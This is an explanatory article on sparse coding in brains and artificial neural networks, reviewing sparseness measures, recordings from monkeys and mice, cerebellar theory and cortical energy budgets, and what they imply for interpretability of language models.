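# Sparse coding in brains and artificial neural networks, and what the comparison says about interpretability

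## What is a sparse representation, and which two kinds of network are being compared?

In sparse coding, each item of information strongly activates only a small share of the available neurons, and different items activate different sets. Neuroscientists use the term for brains, where at any moment a few neurons in a region fire strongly while most are silent or nearly so. AI researchers also use it for artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind today's language models. Bricken's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as something the two kinds of network have in common. It links sparsity to attention, memory and learning, and uses it to examine the inner workings of large language models.

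That last use belongs to interpretability, the effort to explain what a network computes by studying its internal parts. Engineers can print every number inside a language model and still not know what the numbers represent. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings from brain cells, which is one reason people so often compare brains with artificial networks. How useful such a comparison is depends on what the two kinds of network have in common, starting with the neuron.

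### Two kinds of neuron

A biological neuron is a nerve cell that signals by brief electrical pulses. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, divide it into three parts: branching dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, a cell body that combines them, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries the output. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 65 millivolts lower than outside. A signal arriving at an excitatory junction briefly raises this voltage by roughly 1 millivolt, and a signal at an inhibitory junction lowers it. If these changes together lift the voltage 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds and keeps its shape as it travels along the axon. It usually takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes, close together in time, to trigger one outgoing spike.

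Spikes are all-or-nothing, so stronger input produces more spikes rather than larger ones, and a neuron's signal lies in the number and timing of its spikes. This activity is usually summarized as a firing rate, in spikes per second. In *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, a review that draws mainly on recordings from monkeys, Rolls and Treves (2011) concluded that most of the information lies in these rates and that finer timing adds only a little. This partly justifies describing a neuron's response to a picture or a sound with a single number, as most measures of sparseness do.

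At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. In the most common type, the chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a transmitter into a tiny gap. Receptors on the receiving neuron detect the transmitter and open channels that let charged particles in. The fast signal travels one way because the release machinery is on one side and the receptors are on the other. Some neurons also have direct electrical connections. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, often sends its output to more than 10,000 others.

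The artificial neuron is a much simpler object. It goes back to 1943, when, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Its modern descendant is a short formula. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

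output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. The total is 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, which the neuron outputs. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −0.3, so the output is zero. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses, the cut-off at zero to the firing threshold, and the output to a firing rate. Nothing in the formula corresponds to an individual spike or to the passage of time within the cell.

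Artificial neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a language model, "neuron" usually means one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of such layers that recurs throughout the model. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation calculates these changes by passing error signals backwards through the layers.

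### Local, sparse and dense codes

Suppose a network has 100 neurons, each either on or off. The number of different things they can represent depends on how many can be on at the same time.

| Code | Neurons on, out of 100 | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 |
| Sparse | 2 | 4,950 |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million |
| Sparse | 10 | about 17 trillion |
| Dense | any number, typically about half | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

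*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares a local code to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character. A local code is easy to read, but 100 neurons can represent only 100 items. A dense code has more patterns than anyone could use, but no single neuron identifies the item, so reading the code requires the whole population. (In a dense code, at most half the neurons are active, because if more were, swapping the labels "on" and "off" would give an equivalent code with fewer neurons on.) Sparse codes lie between the two, and the table shows how quickly capacity grows once a few neurons can be active together.

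A code can become ambiguous when it has to represent two items at once. In a local code, neurons 3 and 7 being on can only mean items 3 and 7. But if each item is represented by a pair of neurons, and neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are on, the items could be {1,2} with {3,4}, {1,3} with {2,4}, or {1,4} with {2,3}. The network can avoid this ambiguity by leaving most of the 4,950 pairs unused, but then it can represent fewer different items. According to Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, a local code can represent an unlimited number of items at the same time, a sparse code several, and a dense code one.

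### Putting a number on sparseness

Real neurons have graded firing rates, so counting which ones are "on" requires an arbitrary cut-off. A common alternative, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, works on the rates directly. If r stands for the firing rates, then

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

If one neuron in 100 fires at 50 spikes per second and the rest are silent, the mean rate is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The mean of the squared rates is 2,500/100 = 25, so a = 0.25/25 = 0.01. If all 100 fire at 50 spikes per second, the square of the mean and the mean of the squares are both 2,500, so a = 1. In general, when k out of N neurons fire at the same rate and the others are silent, a equals k/N, the share of neurons that are active.

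When firing rates are graded, a is no longer the fraction of neurons that are active. If the rates follow an exponential distribution (many low values, few high ones), the mean of the squares is twice the square of the mean, so a = 0.5, even though the population has no distinct active and silent halves. Background firing matters even more. If the 99 silent neurons in the example instead fire at a steady 5 spikes per second, a rises from 0.01 to about 0.60, although the one strong response is just as distinctive as before. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) recorded from face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys viewing 68 images. The average a was 0.65 using the raw rates, but 0.33 after subtracting each neuron's spontaneous firing. Both figures are correct. The first describes the rates that downstream neurons receive, and the second describes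 how the images changed those rates.

A low *a* means a sparse code, so a "sparseness" of 0.9 on this scale means a dense one. Other researchers rescale the measure so that 0 means dense and 1 means local, so the same published value may mean a sparse code in one paper and a dense code in another. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses the reversed scale for the units of an artificial model, which shows that the formula works for artificial neurons as well as cells.

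The same formula can measure two kinds of sparseness. Population sparseness takes one stimulus and averages over neurons, to measure how few neurons respond to it. Lifetime sparseness takes one neuron and averages over stimuli, to measure how few stimuli drive it. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) observe that earlier studies, both experimental and theoretical, tended to treat the two as interchangeable, but they can differ greatly. If 100 neurons all respond to the same one picture out of 100 and to nothing else, each neuron is highly selective, with a lifetime value of 0.01, but the population value for that picture is 1 because every neuron fires. The two measures agree on average if the neurons respond independently of one another. Electrodes have traditionally sampled one cell at a time, so much of the evidence for sparse coding in brains is about lifetime sparseness, and it supports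 claims about populations only if neurons respond roughly independently.

### Sparse activity and sparse wiring

The sparsity described so far is called activation sparsity in artificial networks, and means that most artificial neurons are at or near zero on a given input. Weight sparsity means that most of the connections between neurons are absent or have a weight of zero. The set of active neurons changes with every input, while the missing connections stay the same once training has ended.

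A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights, or sparse weights without sparse activations. A layer of 100 neurons that reads 100 inputs has 10,000 weights. If all of them are non-zero but only five neurons have outputs above zero on any input, the layer is sparse only in activation. Each neuron could instead keep just five of its 100 weights, leaving 500 in all, and still be active on every input, which would make the layer sparse only in weights. Brains tend to be sparse in both senses, since even with thousands of contacts, a cortical neuron receives input from only a tiny fraction of the other neurons. Describing an artificial network as "sparse, like the brain" therefore doesn't specify which kind of sparsity it has.

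Popular accounts easily conflate sparse activity with sparse parameters. The blog post *Learning in Brains and Machines (2)* begins with evidence that few neurons fire at a time, then moves to statistical methods that push a model's parameters towards zero, and lists easier interpretation of data among the benefits. The methods may well have that benefit, but recordings of neural activity are not evidence for it, because the methods act on parameters. Bricken's thesis is more exact and defines sparsity as a small fraction of neurons being active at any time.

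### Barlow's few active neurons

The idea that perception might rest on very few active neurons owes much to Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex recode their input to remove redundancy, keeping nearly all the information while using as few impulses as possible. His smallest example is a relay with two fibres going in and two coming out. The relay should send no impulses for the most common of the four possible input messages, and impulses in both fibres for the rarest. He added that the cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and that spreading a message over more cells lowers the total number of impulses required.

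He then speculated that, at the extreme, activity in a handful of cells, or even a single one, might represent everything a person perceives at any instant. To make this seem less absurd, Barlow pointed out that a skilled writer can evoke a complex scene at about four words per second from a vocabulary of some 10,000, which carries at most about 53 bits per second. One impulse every tenth of a second, from any of a million cells, could carry up to about 199 bits per second, with each cell firing roughly once a day. Barlow labelled these speculations "for entertainment only", but by 1972 he was seriously defending a more moderate version. *Single Units and Sensation* set out five "dogmas", among them that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons, and that each high-level neuron active in perception corresponds to an event about as complex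 as those that words denote. He suggested that around 1,000 such "cardinal cells" might cover a whole visual scene.

Rolls and Treves reject Barlow's idea of cardinal cells. They report that neurons in the monkey's temporal visual cortex typically respond to several faces, in different degrees, and that an observer could not identify the face the animal saw from most of these neurons individually. Barlow later conceded a separate point in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, that his original hypothesis put too much weight on economizing on the number of neurons.

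If every active neuron in a network were a cardinal cell, standing for something word-like, we could explain the network by compiling a dictionary of its neurons. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the language a text is in. They often model a feature as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' outputs. When features don't line up with individual neurons, a neuron can be polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things, and a dictionary with one entry per neuron no longer works. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. Researchers have responded with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned parts.

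Of the three claims that connect the neuroscience to this problem, the most direct is that sparse codes are readable, because if few units are active on any input, a person can inspect those few and name what each represents. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen, 2004) lists being easier to read out at later stages of processing among the advantages of a sparse code, and Vonderschen (2011) makes the same point about downstream neurons. But a downstream neuron only needs synaptic strengths that produce the right response, whereas a researcher needs a description. Foldiak and Endres note that a network could assign sparse patterns to items at random. Knowing that one neuron in such a code was active would reveal nothing general about the input.

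A broader claim is that brain-like constraints make networks easier for people to understand. Such a constraint could be a penalty on activity, a limit on connections or a learning rule that uses only information available at each synapse. Bricken found that adding noise during training pushes a network towards sparse activity and other brain-like properties. Researchers would need a separate measurement to tell whether people understand the resulting network any better.

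The remaining claim is that a brain cell tends to represent one thing, while an artificial neuron represents several. This would be true almost by definition if the brain used Barlow's cardinal cells. For cells that respond in different degrees to many faces, the claim has to be tested, and the result may depend on how many stimuli an experimenter has time to show.

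## How sparse is the activity of real neurons?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, made the first direct count in an awake primate of how many neurons in the visual cortex respond to a single picture. They recorded from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, using two-photon calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, so a cell carrying a calcium-sensitive fluorescent protein brightens as it fires, and a microscope can follow a thousand such cells at once. Two macaques kept their gaze on a small spot while 2,250 patches of natural scenes appeared one at a time. Each patch was shown three times, for a second each time. The recordings covered 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other, in each case from a patch of upper cortex less than a millimetre wide.

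The team counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's largest response to any image. On average, 6.0 neurons responded strongly to each image in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second, or 0.49% and 0.42% of those recorded. These shares are about a tenth of what earlier measurements had implied, and they are consistent with an energy-based estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons can be substantially active at once.

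The same cells can look sparser just because the experimenter showed more images. The threshold is set relative to each neuron's peak response, which depends on the best image it happened to see, and a larger set is more likely to include a better one. With only 200 images, the average could not have fallen below 0.5%, because every neuron passes the threshold for its own best image. On this measure, the average share of neurons that respond strongly to an image must equal the average share of images that a neuron responds strongly to, since both count the same pairs of neuron and image. Tang and colleagues found that both were about 0.5%, but the match is not evidence, as they took it to be, that lifetime and population sparseness go together. Their finding that the population's response was sharply peaked for every image is more informative, because the same average could have come from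 a few images that excited a large part of the population.

The researchers tested how much information the strong responses carried by building a simple classifier to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey was viewing. It averaged the responses from two presentations of each image, then matched the third presentation to the closest average. Using every neuron, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. When the researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%, about half of what it was with all the responses. Removing only that top 0.5% also halved accuracy, and removing the top 5% reduced it to almost nothing. But the classifier needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other to reach 99% of its full accuracy.

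This result only partly supports the idea that a person can understand a sparse code by inspecting its few active units. The half-dozen most active cells are clearly the place to start, but they carry only about half of what even a simple classifier could extract. The rest depends on hundreds of weak responses that look like background.

### How the count changes with the question

Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, imaged V1 in anaesthetised mice, typically about 560 neurons at a time. They showed the mice 200 natural images, as well as gratings (patterns of stripes drifting in one of eight directions). The share of neurons that responded ranges from 2.5% to 85%, depending on what counts as responding.

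| What counts as responding | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| A significant response to a given natural image, with fluorescence rising by more than 10% | 2.5% |
| A significant response of any size to a given natural image | 3.2% |
| A response to a given grating direction | 12.5% |
| A response to at least one grating direction | 49% |
| A response to at least one of the 200 natural images | 85% |

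The lowest and highest figures are compatible because the set of active cells keeps changing. Any two images shared only about 5% of their responsive cells, so nearly the whole population responded at some point in the experiment. The number of active cells also depended on the type of stimulus, with a grating driving five times as many as a photograph.

Yoshida and Ohki also calculated population sparseness from the graded responses and obtained 0.36 on the scale where 0 means dense. On the Treves–Rolls scale this is an *a* of about 0.64, close to the raw value of 0.65 that Rolls and Tovee found for face-selective neurons in monkeys. The formula includes every small response, most of which the statistical test discards, so the same experiment could support a claim that the code is very sparse or that it is fairly dense.

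The researchers then tried to reconstruct each image from the neural activity. About 20 of the most responsive neurons were enough for the best reconstruction, and adding the remaining cells made it slightly worse. In the monkeys, by contrast, weak responses improved accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. The mouse reconstructions were rough, with a typical correlation of 0.33 between the original and reconstructed pixels. Reconstructing a blurry picture may take fewer neurons than choosing among 2,250 candidates.

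The active cells also varied between presentations of the same image. The activity pattern on a single trial typically had a correlation of only 0.40 with the average pattern, while the reconstructed image had a correlation of 0.85 with the average reconstruction. Neurons with overlapping preferences apparently substituted for one another. Buchan (2019) warns in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse* that this kind of variability can look like sparseness. A neuron that responds to many images, but only on one trial in five, is quiet most of the time without being selective.

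In the largest such survey, the Allen Institute recorded nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 awake mice, using gratings, noise patterns, natural scenes and films. When its researchers grouped the neurons by how reliably they responded to each kind of stimulus, the largest group did not respond reliably to any of them, and this group was larger in the higher visual areas. Yoshida and Ohki, however, found that 82% of neurons in awake mice responded to natural images. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. With about 40 repetitions of each image, a statistical test can detect a small average effect in a neuron that often fails to respond, but a test that requires reliable responses would exclude that neuron.

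Neurons also range continuously from sparse to dense. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports this continuum among 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, in monkeys that saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session.

### What the instruments miss

A conventional metal electrode detects neurons by their spikes, and experimenters typically look for a cell that fires often enough to isolate. This leaves out quiet cells and makes neural activity look less sparse than it is. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) avoided much of this bias by pressing a glass pipette against one cell at a time in awake rats. They located each cell by a change in the pipette's electrical resistance, which occurs whether or not the cell is firing, but they included only cells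 that spiked at least once.

The team analysed 145 neurons, playing them tones, frequency sweeps, bursts of noise or natural sounds. At any instant, fewer than 5% of neurons fired more than 20 spikes per second above their baseline, a low threshold that amounts to one extra spike in the 50-millisecond windows they used. Only about 10% fired significantly more in response to tones or sweeps in a given window, and half of the neurons tested didn't change their firing for any of the sounds. 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes. Many of the most active cells had the narrow spikes typical of inhibitory interneurons, local cells that suppress their neighbours.

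These figures also show why other methods can make activity seem widespread. During the first part of a tone, the mean firing rate rose from 4.9 to 7.0 spikes per second, while the median neuron's rate barely changed. A brain scan pools the activity of many cells, so it could register a clear response to a sound even if most of those cells did not respond.

Barth and Poulet, in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed recordings from the primary sensory areas and found the same inequality, with a minority of neurons producing most of the spikes. Firing is highest in the middle and deep layers of the cortex. In the upper layers, input shifts the voltage of many cells without bringing them to threshold, so spikes are much rarer and some cells are silent. Tang and colleagues imaged layer 2, near the surface, so their 0.5% comes from one of the quieter parts of the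 cortex. It is not an estimate for the whole brain, which matters when comparing brains with artificial networks.

Calcium imaging samples quiet cells better than metal electrodes do, but it distorts firing rates. The indicator in the monkey study, GCaMP5, responds in proportion to firing between about 10 and 150 spikes per second, and can miss activity below 10. A few scattered spikes may therefore look like silence, which makes a code seem sparser. A newer indicator, GCaMP6, saturates above 60 to 80 spikes per second, which flattens the strongest responses and makes a code seem denser. Many of the monkeys' neurons were also too dim to see at rest, so the researchers identified cells by their responses. The 1,225 neurons they counted would therefore exclude any that did not respond to any of the 2,250 images, and including those would lower the percentage further.

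Anaesthesia can raise or lower estimates of how many neurons respond. *Awake perception is associated with dedicated neuronal assemblies in the cerebral cortex* compares the responses of the same auditory neurons to 50 sounds with and without the anaesthetic isoflurane. Many neurons that responded to only a few sounds when awake fell silent under anaesthesia, which reduces the number of active cells, while others responded less specifically. Yoshida and Ohki found that 1.5% of neurons responded to each image in awake mice, compared with 2.5% under anaesthesia, but the two conditions also differed in calcium indicator and number of repetitions, so anaesthesia may not be the cause.

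Even an awake animal in a laboratory usually has its head fixed in front of a screen. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) compared responses to the same images with the eyes still and with the eyes free to move. When an image appeared while a monkey was holding its gaze still, 53% of 217 V1 neurons responded. When the monkey then looked around the image freely, 86% responded to the start of its fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements. Each trial had only one image onset but about 14 to 18 fixations, so part of the increase may come from having more data. Lifetime sparseness also rose in the upper layers, meaning that neurons there became more selective even as more of them responded. Familiarity had the opposite effect on sparseness in *Neuronal Population Activity in Macaque Visual Cortices Dynamically Changes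 through Repeated Fixations*, where sparseness was lower on repeated fixations than on first ones, most consistently in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

In 2026 Parajuli, Franch and Dragoi published wireless recordings from macaques that moved freely and inspected their surroundings. They recorded in V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. Neurons with highly sparse responses were more strongly coupled across the two areas, and they contributed more to encoding what the animal was looking at when it was active than when it was passive. Sparse responses evidently also occur when animals move freely, not only when they are restrained and shown briefly flashed pictures.

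### How few neurons can an animal notice?

Recordings can show that few neurons are active, but not whether so few are enough to affect what an animal does. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) tested this by activating chosen cells in the mouse's barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They gave neurons there a calcium indicator and a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make selected cells fire while a microscope recorded them and their neighbours.

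The mice learned to lick a spout for sugar water whenever they detected the stimulation. Training began with light over the whole area, then targeted groups of 200 and later 100 neurons, and ended with tests on groups as small as five. On average, fewer than half of the targeted cells became active, so the researchers based their estimates on the number they saw respond. About 14 active neurons were enough for a mouse to notice, and performance levelled off at about 37. The number needed for detection fell with practice. Activity in the surrounding network dropped as the targeted cells fired.

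This makes it plausible that a very small group of active neurons can affect the rest of the brain. It is weaker evidence about natural perception, because the neurons were an arbitrary selection, the mice had practised for many sessions, and they only had to report that something had happened, not what it was.

### The cerebellum, where theory predicted sparseness

The most prominent counterexample comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement and contributes to thought. Its granule cells, about 50 billion of them in humans, make up more than half of the brain's neurons. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) describes their wiring. Each incoming mossy fibre contacts tens to hundreds of granule cells, but each granule cell receives input from only four or five mossy fibres. The granule cells send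 signals to Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, each of which receives about a million of these contacts in humans. A separate input, the climbing fibre, carries a teaching signal that changes the strength of the contacts.

Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that granule cells recode the mossy fibres' activity into a much sparser form. According to *Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract*, Marr's version required all four of a granule cell's inputs to be active together for the cell to fire. If 30% of mossy fibres are active, independently of one another, then about 0.8% of granule cells fire (0.3⁴). If two patterns of input share half of their active fibres, they share only about one-sixteenth of their active granule cells (0.5⁴). A Purkinje cell can then learn to respond to one pattern with little effect on its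 response to the other, which is called pattern separation.

The prediction is sensitive to the firing threshold. If two active inputs are enough to make a granule cell fire, the same 30% of mossy fibres will drive about 35% of the granule cells, and the layer won't be sparse.

Granule cells are tiny and tightly packed, so for decades researchers could record only a few at a time, but even those recordings raised doubts about sparse coding. *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs* describes how Henrik Jörntell and colleagues found granule cells in cats that were active at rest, fired bursts of spikes when stimulated, and received inputs of the same kind instead of a mixture. A 2015 review, *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, looked beyond the cerebellum and called the experimental support for sparse coding questionable.

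Later studies imaged whole populations of granule cells. In *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) recorded granule cells in awake zebrafish as the animals' eyes followed a moving scene, and found that a significant fraction of the cells responded at any given time. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* reports that three laboratories working with mice and zebrafish found large populations active at once, in response to sensory stimuli or during actions such as licking and pressing a lever, though some evidence still favoured sparse coding.

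Defenders of the theory have offered explanations for the dense activity. Hull (2020), in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, points out that most of the dense responses came from complex behaviours, when the cerebellum is probably representing many sensations and movements at once. The code for each could be sparse even if the total activity was dense. *What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* suggests that anatomical, physiological and technical factors may account for the discrepancy. One technical concern is that calcium signals outlast the spikes that cause them, so cells that fire in quick succession can appear to be active together.

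Marr and Albus may also have been right about pattern separation but wrong that it requires sparse activity. Hull describes an argument by Cayco-Gajic and Silver that a densely active layer can separate patterns if it has many more cells than inputs and their activity is not strongly correlated. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data*, published in November 2025, is consistent with this view that expansion and decorrelation contribute most. In the model, inhibition lowered the granule cells' firing rates while preserving the information that reached the Purkinje cells. Sparseness may still help when inputs overlap. In an August 2026 model, *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling*, stronger inhibition made granule cell activity sparser and separated overlapping inputs better. Recordings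 are needed to establish what granule cells actually do, and the newest ones fit the original theory somewhat better than earlier ones did. Diedrichsen and McDougle cite recent evidence that the granule cell code is high-dimensional and sparse, and that it combines information from several senses non-linearly, though they regard the details as still largely unknown.

Granule cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, fit the prediction much better. The dentate gyrus has four to five times as many neurons as the area that supplies its input, and theorists have proposed that it too performs pattern separation. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, reports that typically 2% to 4% of dentate granule cells respond to any given experience. *In Vivo Analysis of Medial Perforant Path-Evoked Excitation and Inhibition* found that a mild puff of air excited 2.6% of the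 recorded cells and suppressed the others for about a second.

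## Does the cost of energy explain why brains fire so little?

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in infants the share is close to 50%. Cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the molecule that supplies this energy (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think*, 2025). Brain tissue stores very little energy, so the blood has to supply glucose and oxygen continuously. If each spike uses a lot of ATP and the supply can't grow much, only a small share of neurons can fire strongly at once, which would be a simple explanation for sparse activity.

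### What a spike costs

A resting neuron has more sodium outside its membrane than inside, and more potassium inside than outside. During a spike, sodium flows in and potassium flows out. A protein in the membrane, the sodium-potassium pump, then moves the ions back, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it removes. Some sodium also leaks in while the neuron is silent, so even a neuron that never fires needs a steady supply of ATP.

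The spike leads to more energy use when it reaches the synapses. The transmitter released there lets sodium into the receiving neurons, which use ATP to pump it back out. Neighbouring support cells use more ATP to absorb the transmitter and process it for reuse.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated this energy use for the human cortex by scaling up figures from rats, since human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. One spike in a typical pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. The cell makes some 17,500 synaptic contacts. Although Lennie assumed that half of them fail to release transmitter on any given spike, currents in the receiving neurons still account for 52% of the spike's energy. Carrying the spike along the axon takes 33%, its spread through the dendrites and cell body about 6%, and releasing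 and recycling transmitter the remaining 9%.

### From energy supply to firing rate

Lennie then worked out how much ATP the cortex has left for spikes.

| Quantity | Estimate for human cortex |
|---|---|
| ATP that the cortex makes per minute | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| ATP that the pumps use (about half) | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| ATP that resting neurons and support cells need | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| ATP left for spikes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |
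| Pumping cost of one spike | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| Number of neurons | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules left each minute come to about 340 million per neuron per second. Each spike uses 2.2 billion, so a neuron can fire an average of 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster than this. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. Dividing 50 by 0.16 gives about 312, so one neuron in 312 could signal strongly at any moment if all the others were silent. Many neurons fire a little even when they aren't engaged in a task, so the share that could signal strongly is even smaller.

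This estimate agrees only loosely with the monkey recordings that appeared to confirm it, in which about 0.5% of neurons responded strongly to each picture. Monkey cortex uses about 1.5 times as much glucose per gram as human cortex, and the monkey study defined a strong response by a relative threshold, not a fixed number of spikes.

The body could not easily supply the brain with much more energy. Lennie estimated that an average rate of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses.

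### How firm is the estimate?

The weakest step is subtracting the ATP that resting cells need, about 1.3 × 10²¹ molecules a minute, from the ATP that the pumps use, about 1.7 × 10²¹. A modest error in either figure makes a large difference to the remainder. Published estimates of the pumps' share of total ATP run from 40% to 60%. At 40%, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. The highest published value for glucose consumption gives 0.51. These results differ by a factor of 25, although Lennie concluded that no single uncertainty has a large effect. Raising the failure rate of synapses from 20% to 80% has a much smaller effect, increasing the sustainable rate from 0.12 to 0.24 spikes per second.

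Lennie also made an estimate with assumptions that allow more firing: less reliable synapses, thicker fibres with more insulation, higher glucose consumption and a larger share of energy for the pumps. The sustainable average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, six times the main estimate. At that rate, one neuron in 53 could fire at 50 spikes per second, which would still be a sparse code.

Brain imaging provides a check that depends less on the subtraction. Glucose consumption in the human visual cortex rises by about 50% when people go from darkness to watching a rich flickering pattern. Lennie calculated that if the neurons were silent in the dark, this increase would be enough for one in 63 to fire at 50 spikes per second. If they were already firing at 3 spikes per second, as some monkey recordings suggested, it would be enough for one in 25. These fractions, roughly 2% and 4%, are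 probably near the upper end for any cortical region, because the visual cortex is among the most active.

The estimate for rats changed more. Many of the figures that Lennie scaled up came from *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin. They attributed 47% of the energy for signalling to action potentials (spikes) and 34% to the spikes' effects on receiving neurons. According to BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, they assumed an average rate of 4 spikes per second, the top of the range they considered. Lennie instead derived the rate for humans from the energy supply.

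The rat energy budget used a figure from the squid giant axon because no measurements were available of the currents behind a spike in the fine axons of the cortex. In the squid, potassium starts to flow out while sodium is still flowing in, so the two currents partly cancel and about four times the minimum amount of sodium has to enter. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, modelled seven kinds of neuron and found that several mammalian ones came close to the minimum. In mouse pyramidal cells, the measured factor is about 1.2. With that value in the rat budget, the same energy supports 6.8 spikes per second instead of 4.

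Lennie based the estimate of the energy needed to carry a spike on the same rat energy budget, so the correction also applies to humans. It lowers the energy used for pumping ions from 2.2 billion to about 1.6 billion ATP molecules per spike. The sustainable average rate rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second per neuron, equivalent to one neuron in 230 firing at 50 spikes per second. The conclusion barely changes because synapses accounted for most of the energy even before the correction.

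The limit is much looser for rats, at an average of 6.8 spikes per second, which would let one neuron in seven fire at 50 per second. Neurons in the rat auditory cortex averaged 4.9 spikes per second, within the limit, but a small minority of them produced half the spikes. The same total could have come from all the neurons firing at similar rates, so something other than the size of the energy supply must explain why the rates were so unequal.

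### Where the energy goes

*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculates the whole rat budget using the lower energy estimate for action potentials. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) breaks down energy use in grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. The 2025 percentages include housekeeping, such as making proteins, while the two earlier budgets cover only signalling and resting voltages.

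| Use of energy | 2001 rat budget | 2012 revision | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Currents in receiving neurons | 34% | 50% | 49% (synaptic transmission) |
| Resting voltages | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Calcium entry and transmitter release | not listed separately | 5% | 8% (calcium only) |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Housekeeping | excluded | excluded | 11% |

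The estimated share of energy used by synapses rather than spikes may rise further. In their December 2025 review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, Larios, Sullere and Gu agree that older energy budgets overestimated the energy used by action potentials. They add that these budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the small packets that hold transmitter. When experimenters block ATP production, the sending side of a synapse quickly becomes much worse at recovering its used vesicles. Fast-spiking inhibitory neurons also use more energy per spike than pyramidal cells do, so a budget that treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell misses part of the total.

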